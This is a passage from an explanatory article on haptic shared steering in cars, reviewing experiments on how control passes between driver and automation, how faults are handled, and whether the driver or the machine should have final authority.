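| 1.0 s | 2 | 0 | The motor has begun to hold the wheel gently. |
| 2.0 s | 2 | 0 | The driver hasn't resisted, so the stiffness starts to rise again. |
| 3.5 s | 5 | 0.6 | The driver steers left, and the software stops raising the stiffness. |
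| 3.8 s | 5 | 0.6 | The resistance has lasted 0.3 seconds, so the transfer goes into reverse. |
| 4.3 s | 2.5 | 0.3 | The motor is giving way while the driver holds the same angle. |
| 4.8 s | 0 | 0 | A buzz and a light confirm that the driver is steering alone. |

The reversal takes 1.3 seconds from the first resistance, during which the car travels 18 metres. The driver can hold the chosen steering angle throughout with no more than 0.6 newton metres of torque, so the car avoids the pothole before the reversal is complete. This delay would be far too long if the motor could overpower the driver.

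As the motor softens during the reversal, the driver needs less torque to hold the same angle, and the torque falls below 0.5 newton metres in less than 0.2 seconds. A designer could easily write software that treats this drop as the end of the driver's objection. The software would then stiffen the motor again, the driver would have to push again, and control would swing back and forth. Once the reversal has begun, the software should finish it and require a new proposal before trying again.

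The driver also feels nothing for the first 3.5 seconds, because the wheel is already where the motor would put it. Without the tone, a driver could go from steering alone to sharing control with the motor without knowing it. If there had been no pothole, the stiffness would have reached 10 without the driver agreeing to the transfer. Before such a car allows the driver to look away, it should require a deliberate action, such as pressing a button, rather than treat a limp grip as agreement.

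### Testing whether the driver is ready

When the driver is taking over, the software must also set how quickly the automation's authority falls. Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, make this depend on the driver's condition. A monitoring system rates the driver's attention from posture, gaze and blinking, and the software estimates how stiff the driver's arms are. The software combines these to rate the driver's ability as low, medium or high, and limits the driver's share of authority to 30%, 60%, or 90 to 100%, respectively.

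The driver's actual share is

α = min(α_ref, T_H / T_ref)

where α_ref is the current maximum, T_H is the driver's torque, and T_ref is the torque that the software calculates the car needs to follow its path. If a bend needs 2 newton metres and the driver supplies 0.5, the share is 25%. If the driver supplies 1.6 but the maximum is still 60%, the share is 60%. The automation switches off once the share has stayed above 90% for 1.5 seconds.

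While the share is small, the motor guides the driver's hands towards the right angle, and later it makes only slight corrections. Lv and colleagues tested this with 26 drivers in a real car, at 36 km/h on a closed site. The drivers read news on a phone until a beep and a message prompted them to take over, either in a bend or as the car was about to change lanes. In a comparison condition, control passed to the driver once the driver intervened, and the motor's torque faded by 2.5 newton metres per second.

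Drivers reached stable control after an average of 4.4 seconds with the new interface and about 8 seconds with the fade-out. (Lv and colleagues report a 51% reduction in the bend, but their averages give 45%.) The drivers' torque and the car's turning also varied less with the new interface. The time measure somewhat favours the new interface, because Lv and colleagues count control as stable when the driver's torque matches the torque the software calculates, and the interface pulls the driver's hands towards that torque.

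The same rule makes it hard for a driver to disagree with the automation. The automation supplies whatever part of T_ref is missing, and applies it further along in the steering system, not at the wheel. If the driver turns the other way with 0.5 newton metres in a bend that needs 2, the automation and the guidance together supply 2.5, and according to the equations the car still follows the calculated path. A driver who wants a wider line than the software has planned supplies too little torque to reach 90%, and so can't complete the takeover by steering. Even a driver who has seen something in the road that the software has missed would count as not ready under this test.

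It also stops working on a straight road, where the required torque is close to zero. For that case, Lv and colleagues suggest checking that the driver's hands are on the wheel and that the wheel stays near the centre for a while, though a driver holding it only loosely would also pass this check.

*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) treats the driver and the automation as two players with their own goals, and shifts authority according to how well the driver is doing. It also takes the driver's preferences into account, which might mean that when the transfer ends, the car is already moving as that driver would naturally steer it and needs few corrections. In simulated lane changes, the method improved path tracking and stability compared with conventional transfers. It had not yet been tested with human drivers, so it isn't known whether the software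 can learn a driver's preferences well enough during real takeovers.

### Does the driver know who has control?

People can answer a proposal through force only if they know that one has been made and what their force will do. Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from a computer game in Kucukyilmaz, Sezgin and Basdogan's *Conveying Intentions Through Haptics in Human-Computer Collaboration*. Thirty people used a force-feedback device to roll a ball across a tilting board, hold it at a series of targets and keep it out of pits beside the targets. In one version, they could give the computer control of the ball by easing off and take it back by pressing harder.

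In *Improving Human-Computer Cooperation Through Haptic Role Exchange and Negotiation* (Kucukyilmaz, Oguz and colleagues, 2012), if the player's force stayed below a personal threshold for more than 90% of the last half second, the computer gradually took over during the next second. A force above a second, higher threshold reversed the exchange. The gap between the two thresholds helps prevent control from swinging back and forth.

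In an earlier experiment, the researchers hadn't told the players that this exchange existed. The players failed to use it effectively and did worse than when they and the computer always had equal control. In the new experiment, the researchers explained the exchange and made sure everyone was comfortable with it. This time the players finished faster than with equal control and wasted less of their effort. The explanation is a plausible reason for the improvement, but it may not be the only one, since the comparison is between two experiments.

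Even instructed players could hand over control by accident. They had to press more gently to position the ball precisely, and the software could mistake this for a request for help. Drivers also use little force when steering well on a straight, quiet road. A car that interpreted a light touch as a request for help would therefore take over when the driver was managing well.

The researchers also tested extra signals. Two icons grew and shrank to show how much control the player and the computer each had, a buzz marked each exchange of control, and a slight tremor in the device meant that the computer was in charge. With these signals, players found it easier to tell who was in control and trusted the computer more. They also used their effort slightly less efficiently, perhaps because they had more to attend to, but this drop was statistically significant in only one of the two published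 analyses.

Drivers may need such signals more than the players did. After each kind of transfer in the Leeds experiment, Maggi and colleagues asked drivers how much authority they had felt over the steering. The average answer was about 5 out of 7. It did not differ significantly between the designs, even though a strong motor did much of the steering in some of them and the drivers' hands adapted to the motor's strength.

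The timing of a transfer also matters. *Role Negotiation in a Haptic Shared Control Framework* (2016) examines a driver and an automated system that have both detected an obstacle but chosen different ways around it. The researchers varied when a cue prompted one to lead and the other to follow. Their preliminary results suggest that force feedback can make the car easier to drive and prevent accidents, but do not establish when the cue should come.

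In another game by Kucukyilmaz and colleagues, 24 people shared control of a ball with a computer that conceded to them, competed with them or returned their cooperation. They were better at telling these behaviours apart when they could feel the forces. A driver might likewise feel that a motor is giving way before any display could show it. But force works badly as the only signal in several common situations:

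- **The driver's hands are off the wheel.** The car needs a sound or a voice to get the driver's attention. In van Dintel's mistimed takeovers, the obstacle was already on the road for two seconds before the request, and the drivers didn't notice it until the beep.
- **Driver and automation want the same angle.** No torque passes between them, so a display has to show who is steering.
- **The driver is about to look away.** The car needs a deliberate confirmation, such as a button press, because relaxed hands could mean anything.
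- **The driver cannot or will not take over.** A button or a spoken "no" would separate refusal from silence, and the car could begin its fallback without waiting any longer.

### When the driver refuses and the automation cannot continue

In slides on cars that may request a takeover, Inagaki, a researcher on human-automation cooperation, asks, "What if no response by the driver?" The driver might be asleep or ill, or might have heard the request and decided not to drive. If the automation can handle the road ahead, it can withdraw the request and keep driving. The problem is harder when the car is approaching the limits of its automation and the driver won't steer.

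Refusing to take control is different from ordering the automation to continue, which would require it to steer where its designers don't expect it to steer reliably. If the car slows down and stops, the driver doesn't have to drive and the automation doesn't have to continue. Engineers call this a minimum-risk manoeuvre. A driver who believes that the road ahead is easy and that the request was a mistake can still take the wheel and drive on.

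In the design by Shoji and colleagues, shared steering starts as soon as the car issues the takeover request, and only a confirmed action by the driver turns the automation off. If the driver doesn't react within the time allowed, the car begins the minimum-risk manoeuvre, but the wheel can remain shared. A driver who wakes up then could still guide the car onto the hard shoulder while it slows down. This is the manufacturer's account of a possible application, so it doesn't show how startled or sleepy drivers would behave.

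The longer a car waits for an answer, the less room it has to stop. At 100 km/h, a car that issues its request 7 seconds before the limit has 194 metres left. Braking gently to a stop, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 193 metres, so the car would have to start braking almost as soon as it issued the request. If it waits 4 seconds for an answer, it has 83 metres left and must brake more than twice as hard. A designer can avoid this by having the car issue the request earlier or slow down slightly while it waits. The law also partly determines how long a car must wait.

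The fallback still needs automation that can steer for a little longer. Lv and colleagues, for example, assume that their system can calculate the right steering torque throughout the takeover. If the car requested the takeover because its cameras lost the lane markings, it may only be able to brake in a roughly straight line. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but usually less so than driving on with nobody able to steer.

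A driver's lack of response is easier to interpret if the car has given the driver a reason to act. *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, by Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, deals with cars that steer themselves but require the driver to keep hold of the wheel. A sleeping driver's hands can stay on the wheel, so holding it is not enough evidence that someone is driving. Existing ways of detecting drowsiness tend to be unreliable, so the paper uses a scheme in which both driver and automation can control the car to identify a drowsy driver, prevent the car from leaving its lane and bring it to a stop.

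A driver may also object to the stop itself. A driver who takes the wheel and accelerates has accepted the takeover after all, provided the car can detect that the movement was deliberate. If the driver presses the accelerator without taking the wheel, the car should keep slowing down, because the driver is asking for more speed without agreeing to steer. A voice should then tell the driver that they must take the wheel to continue.

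## What happens in experiments when either the driver or the machine is wrong?

A driver who resists the motor may have seen something the software missed, or may not have noticed something it detected. Experimenters create these situations by hiding a hazard from the automation or from the driver, or by making the motor steer where it shouldn't, and then record any collisions. Many of these experiments use silent failures, in which the automation makes an error without warning.

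### The motorcyclist that the software ignores

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues exposed 24 drivers to a silent failure eight times each. The drivers wore a virtual reality headset, held a motorised steering wheel, and overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. Each drive lasted about 103 seconds at a constant 50 km/h, and the drivers had no pedals. At some point in every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected him, and only the driver could prevent the collision.

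In four of the eight drives, driver and automation shared the steering, so the driver had to hold the car away from the motorcyclist while the motor kept pulling. In the other four, they traded control. The automation gave way when the driver's torque reached the 0.2 newton metre limit, and gradually returned once the torque had stayed below it for more than a second.

With shared steering, drivers reacted sooner by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. The minimum time to collision was also longer, by 0.35 standard deviations. Time to collision is how long the car would have taken to hit the motorcyclist if both had carried on as they were. The study used this minimum as its measure of safety, but it doesn't count collisions, so the results can't show how many crashes either design would prevent.

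The reaction times may not show when drivers decided to intervene. The researchers measured the time until the driver's torque first opposed the motor's with shared steering, and until the automation lost its authority with traded control. Either could happen before the driver had decided anything, because the mass of a hand alone resists a moving wheel. The difference in margin doesn't have this problem, but it is statistically weaker (p = 0.03). It was one of eight comparisons between the two designs and would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

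The result is still plausible, because under traded control a driver can let the automation steer only by applying almost no force to the wheel. If the car then turns towards a motorcyclist, the driver has to build up the force to correct it from almost zero. A driver who shares the steering is already holding the wheel and feels it move the wrong way. Drivers' peak torque was also lower with shared steering, even though the motor never switched off, probably because drivers who react early need to make only a small correction.

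After each drive, the drivers rated their experience from 1 to 10. The questions were based on the idea of meaningful human control, which requires that a machine respond to people's reasons and that someone can be held responsible for what it does. Drivers rated shared steering higher for control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust. They felt about equally responsible in both modes. These comparisons were exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests.

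One of the researchers' predictions did hold up. The more the driver's torque and the motor's torque opposed each other during a drive, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The software followed a recorded path with fixed settings and did not detect intentions at all. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. A carmaker could therefore raise this rating without improving the software's ability to recognise what drivers want.

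Feeling understood also seems to differ from feeling in control. With shared steering, drivers who fought the motor more tended to report more control, perhaps because they felt themselves overpower it. Drivers who reacted later to the failure also reported more control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like one's own action than an early, small one. If so, drivers' sense of control is a poor guide to how safely they handle a fault.

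George and colleagues recruited students and researchers aged 23 to 36, and don't claim that their findings hold for drivers in general. They treat the results as preliminary evidence for their way of measuring control. They chose simple versions of both designs, without takeover requests, warning sounds or a path that adapted to the driver. The speed was fixed, so drivers couldn't brake, which is an obvious response to a motorcyclist. The driver was right every time, and they leave cases where the driver is wrong to future experiments.

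Drivers in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment hit more undetected obstacles with a light spring than without one. This result and the Delft result can both be true, because Griffiths and Gillespie compared shared steering with driving alone, while the Delft researchers compared it with automation that steered by itself. Shared steering may make it harder to avoid what the automation has missed than driving alone does, but easier than taking over from such automation does.

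*Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) reports a similar result with an accelerator pedal. At the end of each drive, the automation lost track of the car ahead. When the automation had been controlling the pedal alone, it accelerated towards that car, and 5 of 24 drivers crashed. When drivers had shared control through force on the pedal, the gap never came close to zero. The difference in crashes was not statistically significant, and the result may not apply to steering, because drivers use a pedal only to adjust speed but must choose a direction when they steer.

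### Firm when right, firm when wrong

Both of these experiments changed who was steering when the fault occurred. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead changed how hard it was to resist the motor, and tested each design both when the automation was right and when it was wrong. They divided 48 drivers aged 20 to 30 into three groups of 16. One group had a soft motor, another had a motor about three times as stiff, and the last had a wheel that the software disconnected from the tyres during a swerve.

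The experimenters told all the drivers that the automation would always switch on and help. It did so for nine drives at 60 km/h, steering around eight obstacles per driver. The drivers therefore had good reason to rely on it when it failed in the tenth drive.

As the earlier figures showed, when the swerve was correct, drivers hit fewer obstacles with the stiff motor than with the soft one, and none with the disconnected wheel. When the car steered half of the drivers towards oncoming traffic for no reason, drivers did best with the soft motor and worst with the disconnected wheel, because the force that kept startled drivers from spoiling a good manoeuvre also kept alert drivers from stopping a bad one.

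For the other half of the drivers, the automation failed in the tenth drive by doing nothing when an obstacle appeared. Two of the eight drivers with the soft motor hit the obstacle, as did four with the stiff motor and six of those whom the software usually disconnected. These differences were not statistically significant. If they are real, the drivers must have learned different habits in the previous nine drives, because the motor never switched on in the tenth and its strength could not have had an effect. Those in the disconnected group said they had relied on the automation, and either did not react or reacted very late.

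Even a swerve that missed the obstacle could be dangerous, which the obstacle counts don't show. The car's furthest move to the left averaged 4.12 metres with the stiff motor, 4.08 with the soft motor and 3.70 with the disconnected wheel. The lanes were 4 metres wide, so a typical swerve put the car in the middle of the oncoming lane. A few drivers with the stiff motor went over the far edge of the road. Bhardwaj and colleagues think these drivers may have fought the motor at first and then suddenly given way when they saw the obstacle, which would have sent the wheel past the software's target angle.

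The researchers also measured how long drivers needed to take back control after a correct swerve. Once the car had returned to its lane, a message prompted the driver to take over, which they did by pressing a red button. The researchers had expected the disconnected drivers to take longer, but the average times did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.348). This is mildly reassuring about what happens after an emergency, but it provides little evidence about regaining control during a fault, when the car is moving towards another vehicle and no message prompts the driver.

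*Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2018) describes a milder version of this trade-off in ordinary guidance, outside emergencies. A high level of haptic authority helps drivers perform better, but it also creates large opposing torques and makes drivers less willing to accept the system. Designers usually keep this level constant, but Zwaan and colleagues propose two ways to vary it during the drive.

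Bhardwaj and colleagues also suggest varying the motor's stiffness. The motor would be stiff in emergencies when the automation's confidence is high, and soft when confidence is low, so that the driver can overpower it. This would help with faults that the software can detect, such as a camera blinded by the sun. In a silent failure, however, the software detects no problem. If it mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian with high confidence, the motor will be at its stiffest during a swerve that the driver needs to stop. Whether the firm design is worth having therefore depends heavily on how often such mistakes occur compared with real emergencies.

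### When the driver misses the hazard

In the emergency experiment, the drivers could see the obstacle, and their only mistake was interfering with the automation. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a harder case, in which drivers couldn't see some of the obstacles. Eleven drivers steered a simulated military vehicle at 10 metres per second along a winding road with ten obstacles on its centreline. In each run, two obstacles did not appear on the screen and two others were missing from the automation's data. The driver and the automation could both detect the remaining six.

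The researchers compared three ways of combining driver and automation. With "Autopilot", the driver took over by pressing a button. With "Active Safety", the automation took over when it predicted a collision. The third was haptic shared control, in which neither took over from the other. The drivers and the automation also each steered alone for comparison.

All three combinations reduced collisions with obstacles that one party had missed, compared with that party steering alone. This improvement was easy to achieve, since a driver alone can avoid an invisible obstacle only by luck. Adding a second party also caused occasional collisions with obstacles that both could detect. Autopilot performed worst when the automation had missed the obstacle, and Active Safety performed worst when the driver had. Haptic shared control gave the best overall performance.

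The weak result for Active Safety is surprising because the system is meant to help a driver who has missed something. Its sudden takeover may have led drivers to resist a swerve they saw no reason for. With haptic shared control, the driver would have felt the wheel begin to turn. The automation also recalculated its path every 0.3 seconds from the wheel's current angle, so if a driver had begun to pass an obstacle on the left, it could plan to pass on the left too. This would have shortened many disagreements about which side to pass on.

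The researchers had told the drivers that some obstacles would be invisible and that the automation might help avoid them, so the drivers had good reason to give way to an unexplained pull on the wheel. In ordinary traffic, a driver who hadn't been told this and saw an empty road would more naturally conclude that the system had made a mistake. Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, test how drivers' understanding of what a system can do affects their trust and performance in critical lane changes.

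Drivers miss hazards more often because they are distracted than because the hazards are invisible. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) reports a simulator experiment in which 18 people drove through double lane changes, both attentive and distracted. They had either no steering guidance, guidance of fixed strength, or adaptive guidance, whose strength depended on muscle activity in the forearm. Whether drivers were attentive or distracted, their workload and risk of leaving the lane were lower with adaptive guidance than with fixed guidance or none.

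With the fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the motor, and they completed the double lane change somewhat faster. Following the motor is the best thing a distracted driver can do if the motor is right. But a driver who has learned to do this when distracted will also offer little resistance if the motor is wrong, and is less likely to notice the error by looking at the road.

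### A wheel that becomes easier to turn

Most of these designs choose a direction for the driver, and it can be the wrong one. *Reducing Steering Wheel Stiffness is beneficial in Supporting Evasive Maneuvers* (della Penna, van Paassen and colleagues, 2010) describes a design meant to help drivers avoid an obstacle without choosing a side for them. As the car approaches the obstacle, the motor reduces the stiffness that normally holds the wheel near the centre, so it is easier to steer left or right. Once the driver picks a side, the motor supports that choice and stops the wheel from going too far.

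In extreme cases the stiffness becomes negative, so the wheel pushes away from the centre. In the spring model from earlier, suppose the driver aims 0.1 radians to the left with an arm stiffness of 5 newton metres per radian. With a normal centring stiffness of 2, the wheel settles at 5 × 0.1 / (5 + 2), or about 0.07 radians. If the software changes the 2 to −2, the wheel settles at 5 × 0.1 / (5 − 2), or about 0.17 radians, so the same small effort turns it more than twice as far. If the driver's arms are less stiff than 2, they can't hold the wheel in the middle and it tips to one side or the other, so a driver who insists on going straight has to tense up.

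Ten people tested the steering support in a simplified simulator, with between one and six seconds to avoid an obstacle. With support, crashes fell from 45% to 15%, and the average response time fell from 500 to 250 milliseconds. Drivers also hit fewer obstacles when they could not see the road and had only the feel of the wheel, a condition close to complete inattention. In less urgent cases, they worked slightly harder with support than without it. The researchers think that people with more time to choose need better guidance on the path.

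The experiment did not test what happens when the support switches on by mistake. This would probably do less harm than a false swerve, since the motor would not be steering towards anything, but it would make the car more sensitive to small forces on the wheel. In the example, a bump that applies 0.3 newton metres to the wheel would normally turn it by 0.04 radians. With negative stiffness, the same bump would turn it by 0.1 radians, and the car might change lanes if the driver's arms were relaxed. The obstacle was also in the middle of an otherwise open course, where left and right were equally good. On a road with a cyclist on one side, the support would also make it easier to steer towards the cyclist.

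### Help that stops without warning

Automation can also fail by no longer helping, as it did for half of the drivers in the tenth drive of the emergency experiment. If this happens in a bend, the wheel starts to straighten, as it does after a sudden transfer of control, and the driver has to notice and steer more.

*Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) uses a mathematical model to simulate drivers who rely on the guidance to different degrees. In the simulation, the guidance failed at the first curve, 70 seconds into the drive. The model assumed that drivers would keep steering for one second as if the motor were still helping, though people may need more or less time to adjust depending on what they are doing. The researchers conclude that guidance which makes lane keeping more accurate also causes a sudden drop in performance when it fails. They expect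 that a driver might weigh the added accuracy against that drop and rely on the system less.

How much help a driver loses in a fault depends on how much the motor was contributing beforehand. Some lane-keeping systems apply torque continuously, and others only when the car strays outside a band around the middle of the lane. Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020) compared the effectiveness and driver acceptance of three such designs for trucks. A system that acts only outside the band leaves drivers steering for themselves most of the time, so they should hardly notice if it fails while the car is inside the band, and may not discover the fault until they drift out of the lane and nothing pushes them back.

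### The results side by side

The table groups results from this section and the earlier ones by who was wrong. "Disconnected" means the software ignored the driver's steering for at least part of the manoeuvre.

| Who was wrong, and how | How firm the automation was | Outcome | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: startled by a correct swerve | Soft | 29 of 128 obstacles hit | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
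| | Stiff | 6 of 128 hit | |
| | Disconnected | 0 of 128 hit | |
| Driver: slow to avoid an obstacle | Wheel made easier to turn either way | Crashes fell from 45% to 15% | della Penna and colleagues |
| Automation: swerved towards traffic | Soft | 3 of 8 drivers crashed | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
| | Stiff | 7 of 8 crashed | |
| | Disconnected | 8 of 8 crashed | |
| Automation: swerved for no reason | Disconnected until the driver had steered 22 degrees against it | 42 of 42 drivers went more than 0.85 metres off course | Hesse and colleagues |
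| Automation: did nothing at an obstacle | Soft, stiff or disconnected in earlier drives | 2, 4 and 6 of 8 hit it (not significant) | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
| Automation: did not detect obstacles on its path | Light spring | 2.8% hit, compared with 0.57% without the spring | Griffiths and Gillespie |
| Automation: steered towards a motorcyclist | Shared, compared with switching off at 0.2 newton metres | Earlier reactions and a larger margin when shared | George and colleagues |

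The percentages are not comparable between experiments, mainly because the drivers had different amounts of time to avoid an obstacle: about one second in the emergency experiment, about three in Izadi's and four in *Who's the Boss?* The same motor may be dangerous when drivers have one second and only annoying when they have four. Izadi's drivers hit few obstacles even when the automation steered for the opposite side. The forces were far smaller in that experiment, but the drivers also had time to feel the pull, decide that it was wrong and steer against it.

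The effect of a softer motor also depends on the kind of error. When the automation steers somewhere it shouldn't, the driver has to overpower the motor, which is easier if the motor is softer. When the automation fails to react, there may be no force to overcome, and the outcome depends on the driver's attention. A softer motor then helps only if it has kept the driver more involved beforehand. The two, four and six collisions in the emergency experiment are weak evidence that it does, but there were too few drivers to tell.

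### Force, fear and rare faults in a simulator

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, where an experimenter can repeat the same fault at the same point on the road for every driver, and nobody gets hurt when a driver fails to correct it. This repeatability makes simulators good for comparing designs, but they are much worse for estimating how many people would crash in real cars.

A simulator with a strong motor can reproduce the torque on the wheel quite well. The one in *Who's the Boss?* could apply up to 66 newton metres, far more than any driver should have to resist. What the rest of the body feels is harder to reproduce. To move 2 metres sideways within a second, a car needs a sideways acceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared, or about 40% of gravity. This throws the driver's body and arms in the opposite direction, so the driver feels the swerve immediately.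 In a simulator that doesn't move, like those in both of Bhardwaj's experiments, drivers can only see the swerve on the screen and feel it through the wheel. They may notice it later than they would on the road, but there is also no sideways acceleration that could push their arms and disturb their steering.

*Study on the driver-steering wheel interaction in emergency situations* (2020) argues that assistance systems need detailed knowledge of how people and vehicles interact in order to intervene correctly. It also argues that steering wheels with built-in sensors could improve haptic guidance.

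Fear is almost entirely missing from these experiments. George and colleagues warn that their drivers may have felt safer and taken more risks than they would have in traffic. It isn't obvious which way this changes the results. A frightened driver might grip the wheel harder and stop a false swerve sooner, but might also freeze or fight a correct swerve that a calm volunteer would accept.

Failures are also much more frequent in experiments than on the road. The Delft drivers met eight in about 14 minutes of automated and manual driving, after the researchers had told them that the system was still in development and that they would need to intervene. On the road, a driver who covers 12,500 kilometres a year and meets a serious fault once in 50,000 kilometres would drive for four years before the first one. The emergency experiment was closer to this, because drivers were told that the automation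 would always help and met only one fault, at the end. But that fault still came within a two-hour session, when the drivers were waiting for something to jump into the road, and a session of that length can't show how drivers adapt over months.

Because a driver can be surprised only once, each driver in the emergency experiment faced a single fault. This also limited the data to eight drivers per design for each type of fault. With three crashes out of eight, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76% (a 95% confidence interval), and with seven out of eight, from 47% to almost 100%. The difference between the soft and stiff motors is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The Delft researchers instead exposed each driver to repeated faults, which gives many more faults to analyse but only from drivers who expect them.

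Hesse and colleagues found that no driver could keep a false swerve within 0.85 metres, both in a real car at 30 km/h and in a simulator at 100 km/h. The designs differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that drivers' trouble with false swerves is not an artefact of simulators. Schneider and colleagues also had a real car steer to the left on an empty road, and most drivers resisted, as drivers in simulators do.

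Other real-car tests, such as those by Lv and colleagues and in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, examined how well the technology works when nothing goes wrong. Researchers can't responsibly steer an unsuspecting driver towards oncoming traffic at 100 km/h, so evidence about fast, frightening and unexpected faults would have to come from real incidents. That evidence would help answer this question only if the car had recorded the torque from the driver's hands as well as the path it took.

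## Who should have the last word?

A firm steering motor helps when the driver is wrong and does harm when the automation is wrong. Better sensors would make the automation's mistakes rarer, but as long as it makes any, a designer has to decide whether the driver's mistakes or the automation's should be easier to correct.

### The case for the driver

The traditional answer comes from aviation, where Billings argued for "human-centred automation", in which the human must always be in control. Abbink and colleagues drew on his work for their guidelines. A steering motor meets the first guideline only if drivers can overpower it.

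Much of the argument for letting the driver prevail rests on errors that nobody has foreseen. A carmaker can prepare for a camera blinded by the sun, but not for every lorry with a load sticking out. If the driver can always prevail, a software error causes a crash only when the driver also fails to correct it, whereas if the software prevails, its error alone can cause one. Abbink and colleagues cite Norman, who wrote in 1990 that designers of automation should assume that errors will occur and allow for the worst situations. They add that engineers tend to play down the errors of automation.

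Who has authority also affects people's skills over time. Abbink and colleagues, drawing on work by Lee, describe a vicious circle. Pilots who rely on an imperfect autopilot lose some of their skill and make mistakes. Regulators may respond by giving more tasks to the automation, which erodes the pilots' skill further. If something similar happened to drivers, accident figures showing that they steer worse than software would partly reflect the skill they had lost by relying on earlier automation.

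### The case for the machine

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that the human should not always have final authority, because it is no use to a driver who is asleep or hasn't seen the car in the blind spot. Drivers can overlook a hazard, misjudge it or fail to predict what will happen next, and even a driver who understands the situation perfectly may have too little time to act. Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether a machine that has detected the danger should do nothing because nobody has told it to act.

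Inagaki and Sheridan also question the common argument that it is only fair for drivers to have the authority because they bear the responsibility for safety. They doubt that it is wise to blame a driver merely for having had all the authority if the accident left hardly any time to react.

Drivers can err by failing to act or by taking the wrong action. In Inagaki and Sheridan's example of a failure to act, the car in front slows sharply and the driver doesn't brake. The machine can sound a warning or brake by itself. Automatic braking prevents more accidents, because a warning works only if the driver heeds it in time. But a mistaken emergency stop does more harm than a mistaken warning, because another car may hit the braking car from behind.

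Their example of a wrong action is a lane change into the path of a faster car coming from behind. This case is harder for the software because it can easily check whether a driver is pressing the brake, but it has to infer a lane change before the car starts to move over.

### Soft and hard protection

In Inagaki and Sheridan's model of the lane change, the software first looks for signs that the driver intends to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror. If it detects this intention, it checks whether the other lane is safe to enter, and it opposes the driver only if it judges the lane unsafe. It can be wrong about the driver's intention or the lane's safety.

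The software can oppose the driver with a warning, which doesn't affect the steering. It can also use *soft protection*, which makes the steering wheel slightly stiffer than usual, but the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. With *hard protection*, the software temporarily ignores the driver's steering, so the driver can't change lanes however hard they push.

If the lane change is dangerous, the probability of preventing an accident is

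- with a warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)
- with soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
- with hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

A stands for a lane change by the driver, U for an unsafe lane, and BO for a driver who breaks off the manoeuvre. Letters in quotation marks are the software's judgements, and letters without them describe what is actually the case, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the software judges an unsafe lane to be unsafe. Hard protection always does at least as well as the other two, because it doesn't depend on the driver breaking off.

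If the lane is safe (S), the probability of wrongly opposing the driver is the same in all three cases:

P("A"|A) × P("U"|S)

A mistaken warning is annoying, mistaken soft protection makes the driver push harder, and mistaken hard protection prevents the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan expect such mistakes to be hard to eliminate, because engineers prefer a false alarm to a missed danger and no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk.

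The software may also activate protection when the driver has no intention of changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the driver may never notice, because drivers feel the resistance only when they turn the wheel. They count this as an advantage over a warning, which everyone in the car would hear. The advantage is smaller if the driver then has to steer around a pothole, because the wheel will resist that too.

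Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the software's two checks fail independently. This is reasonable if one uses a camera facing the driver and the other a radar facing backwards. It would be more serious if the software tended to make errors when the driver did. Heavy spray, for instance, may hide a car from both the driver and a rear camera, so the software would do worst in the lane changes where the driver most needed it.

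### 100,000 lane changes

Determining which kind of protection is preferable requires putting numbers into the formulas. The numbers here are invented. Drivers make 100,000 lane changes, of which 100 are unsafe. The software detects the driver's intention 95% of the time, recognises 90% of unsafe lanes, and mistakes 2% of safe lanes for unsafe ones. When soft protection opposes an unsafe lane change, 70% of drivers give way.

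Hard protection prevents 85.5 dangerous lane changes (100 × 0.95 × 0.90), and soft protection prevents 70% of those, or about 60. Both also oppose about 1,898 drivers whose lane changes are safe (99,900 × 0.95 × 0.02).

| | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous lane changes prevented | 60 | 86 |
| Dangerous lane changes that still happen | 40 | 14 |
| Correct drivers opposed | 1,898 | 1,898 |
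| What happens to the correct drivers | They have to push harder | They can't change lanes |

The software opposes 22 correct drivers for every dangerous one, even though it misjudges only one safe lane change in fifty. Safe lane changes are so much more common than dangerous ones that when the wheel stiffens, the driver is making a mistake only about 4% of the time.

Hard protection prevents about 26 more dangerous lane changes than soft protection, but it also blocks 1,898 correct drivers whom soft protection would only have resisted, or 74 for each extra dangerous lane change prevented. If every dangerous lane change would have ended in an accident, hard protection is worth it only if the extra harm of fully blocking a correct driver, rather than resisting one, is less than about 1/74 of the harm of an accident. If only one in ten would have ended in an accident, the limit is 1/740.

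A driver who misses a motorway exit loses a few minutes, which is probably less than either limit, so hard protection seems worthwhile on this measure. But some drivers change lanes because something is wrong in their own lane, such as a stopped lorry, and blocking them could cause a collision. If one in 74 blocked drivers is in that position, hard protection causes one accident for every additional accident it prevents compared with soft protection. A designer who wants to use it therefore needs to know how often drivers change lanes to avoid something the software hasn't detected.

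### What a determined push can reveal

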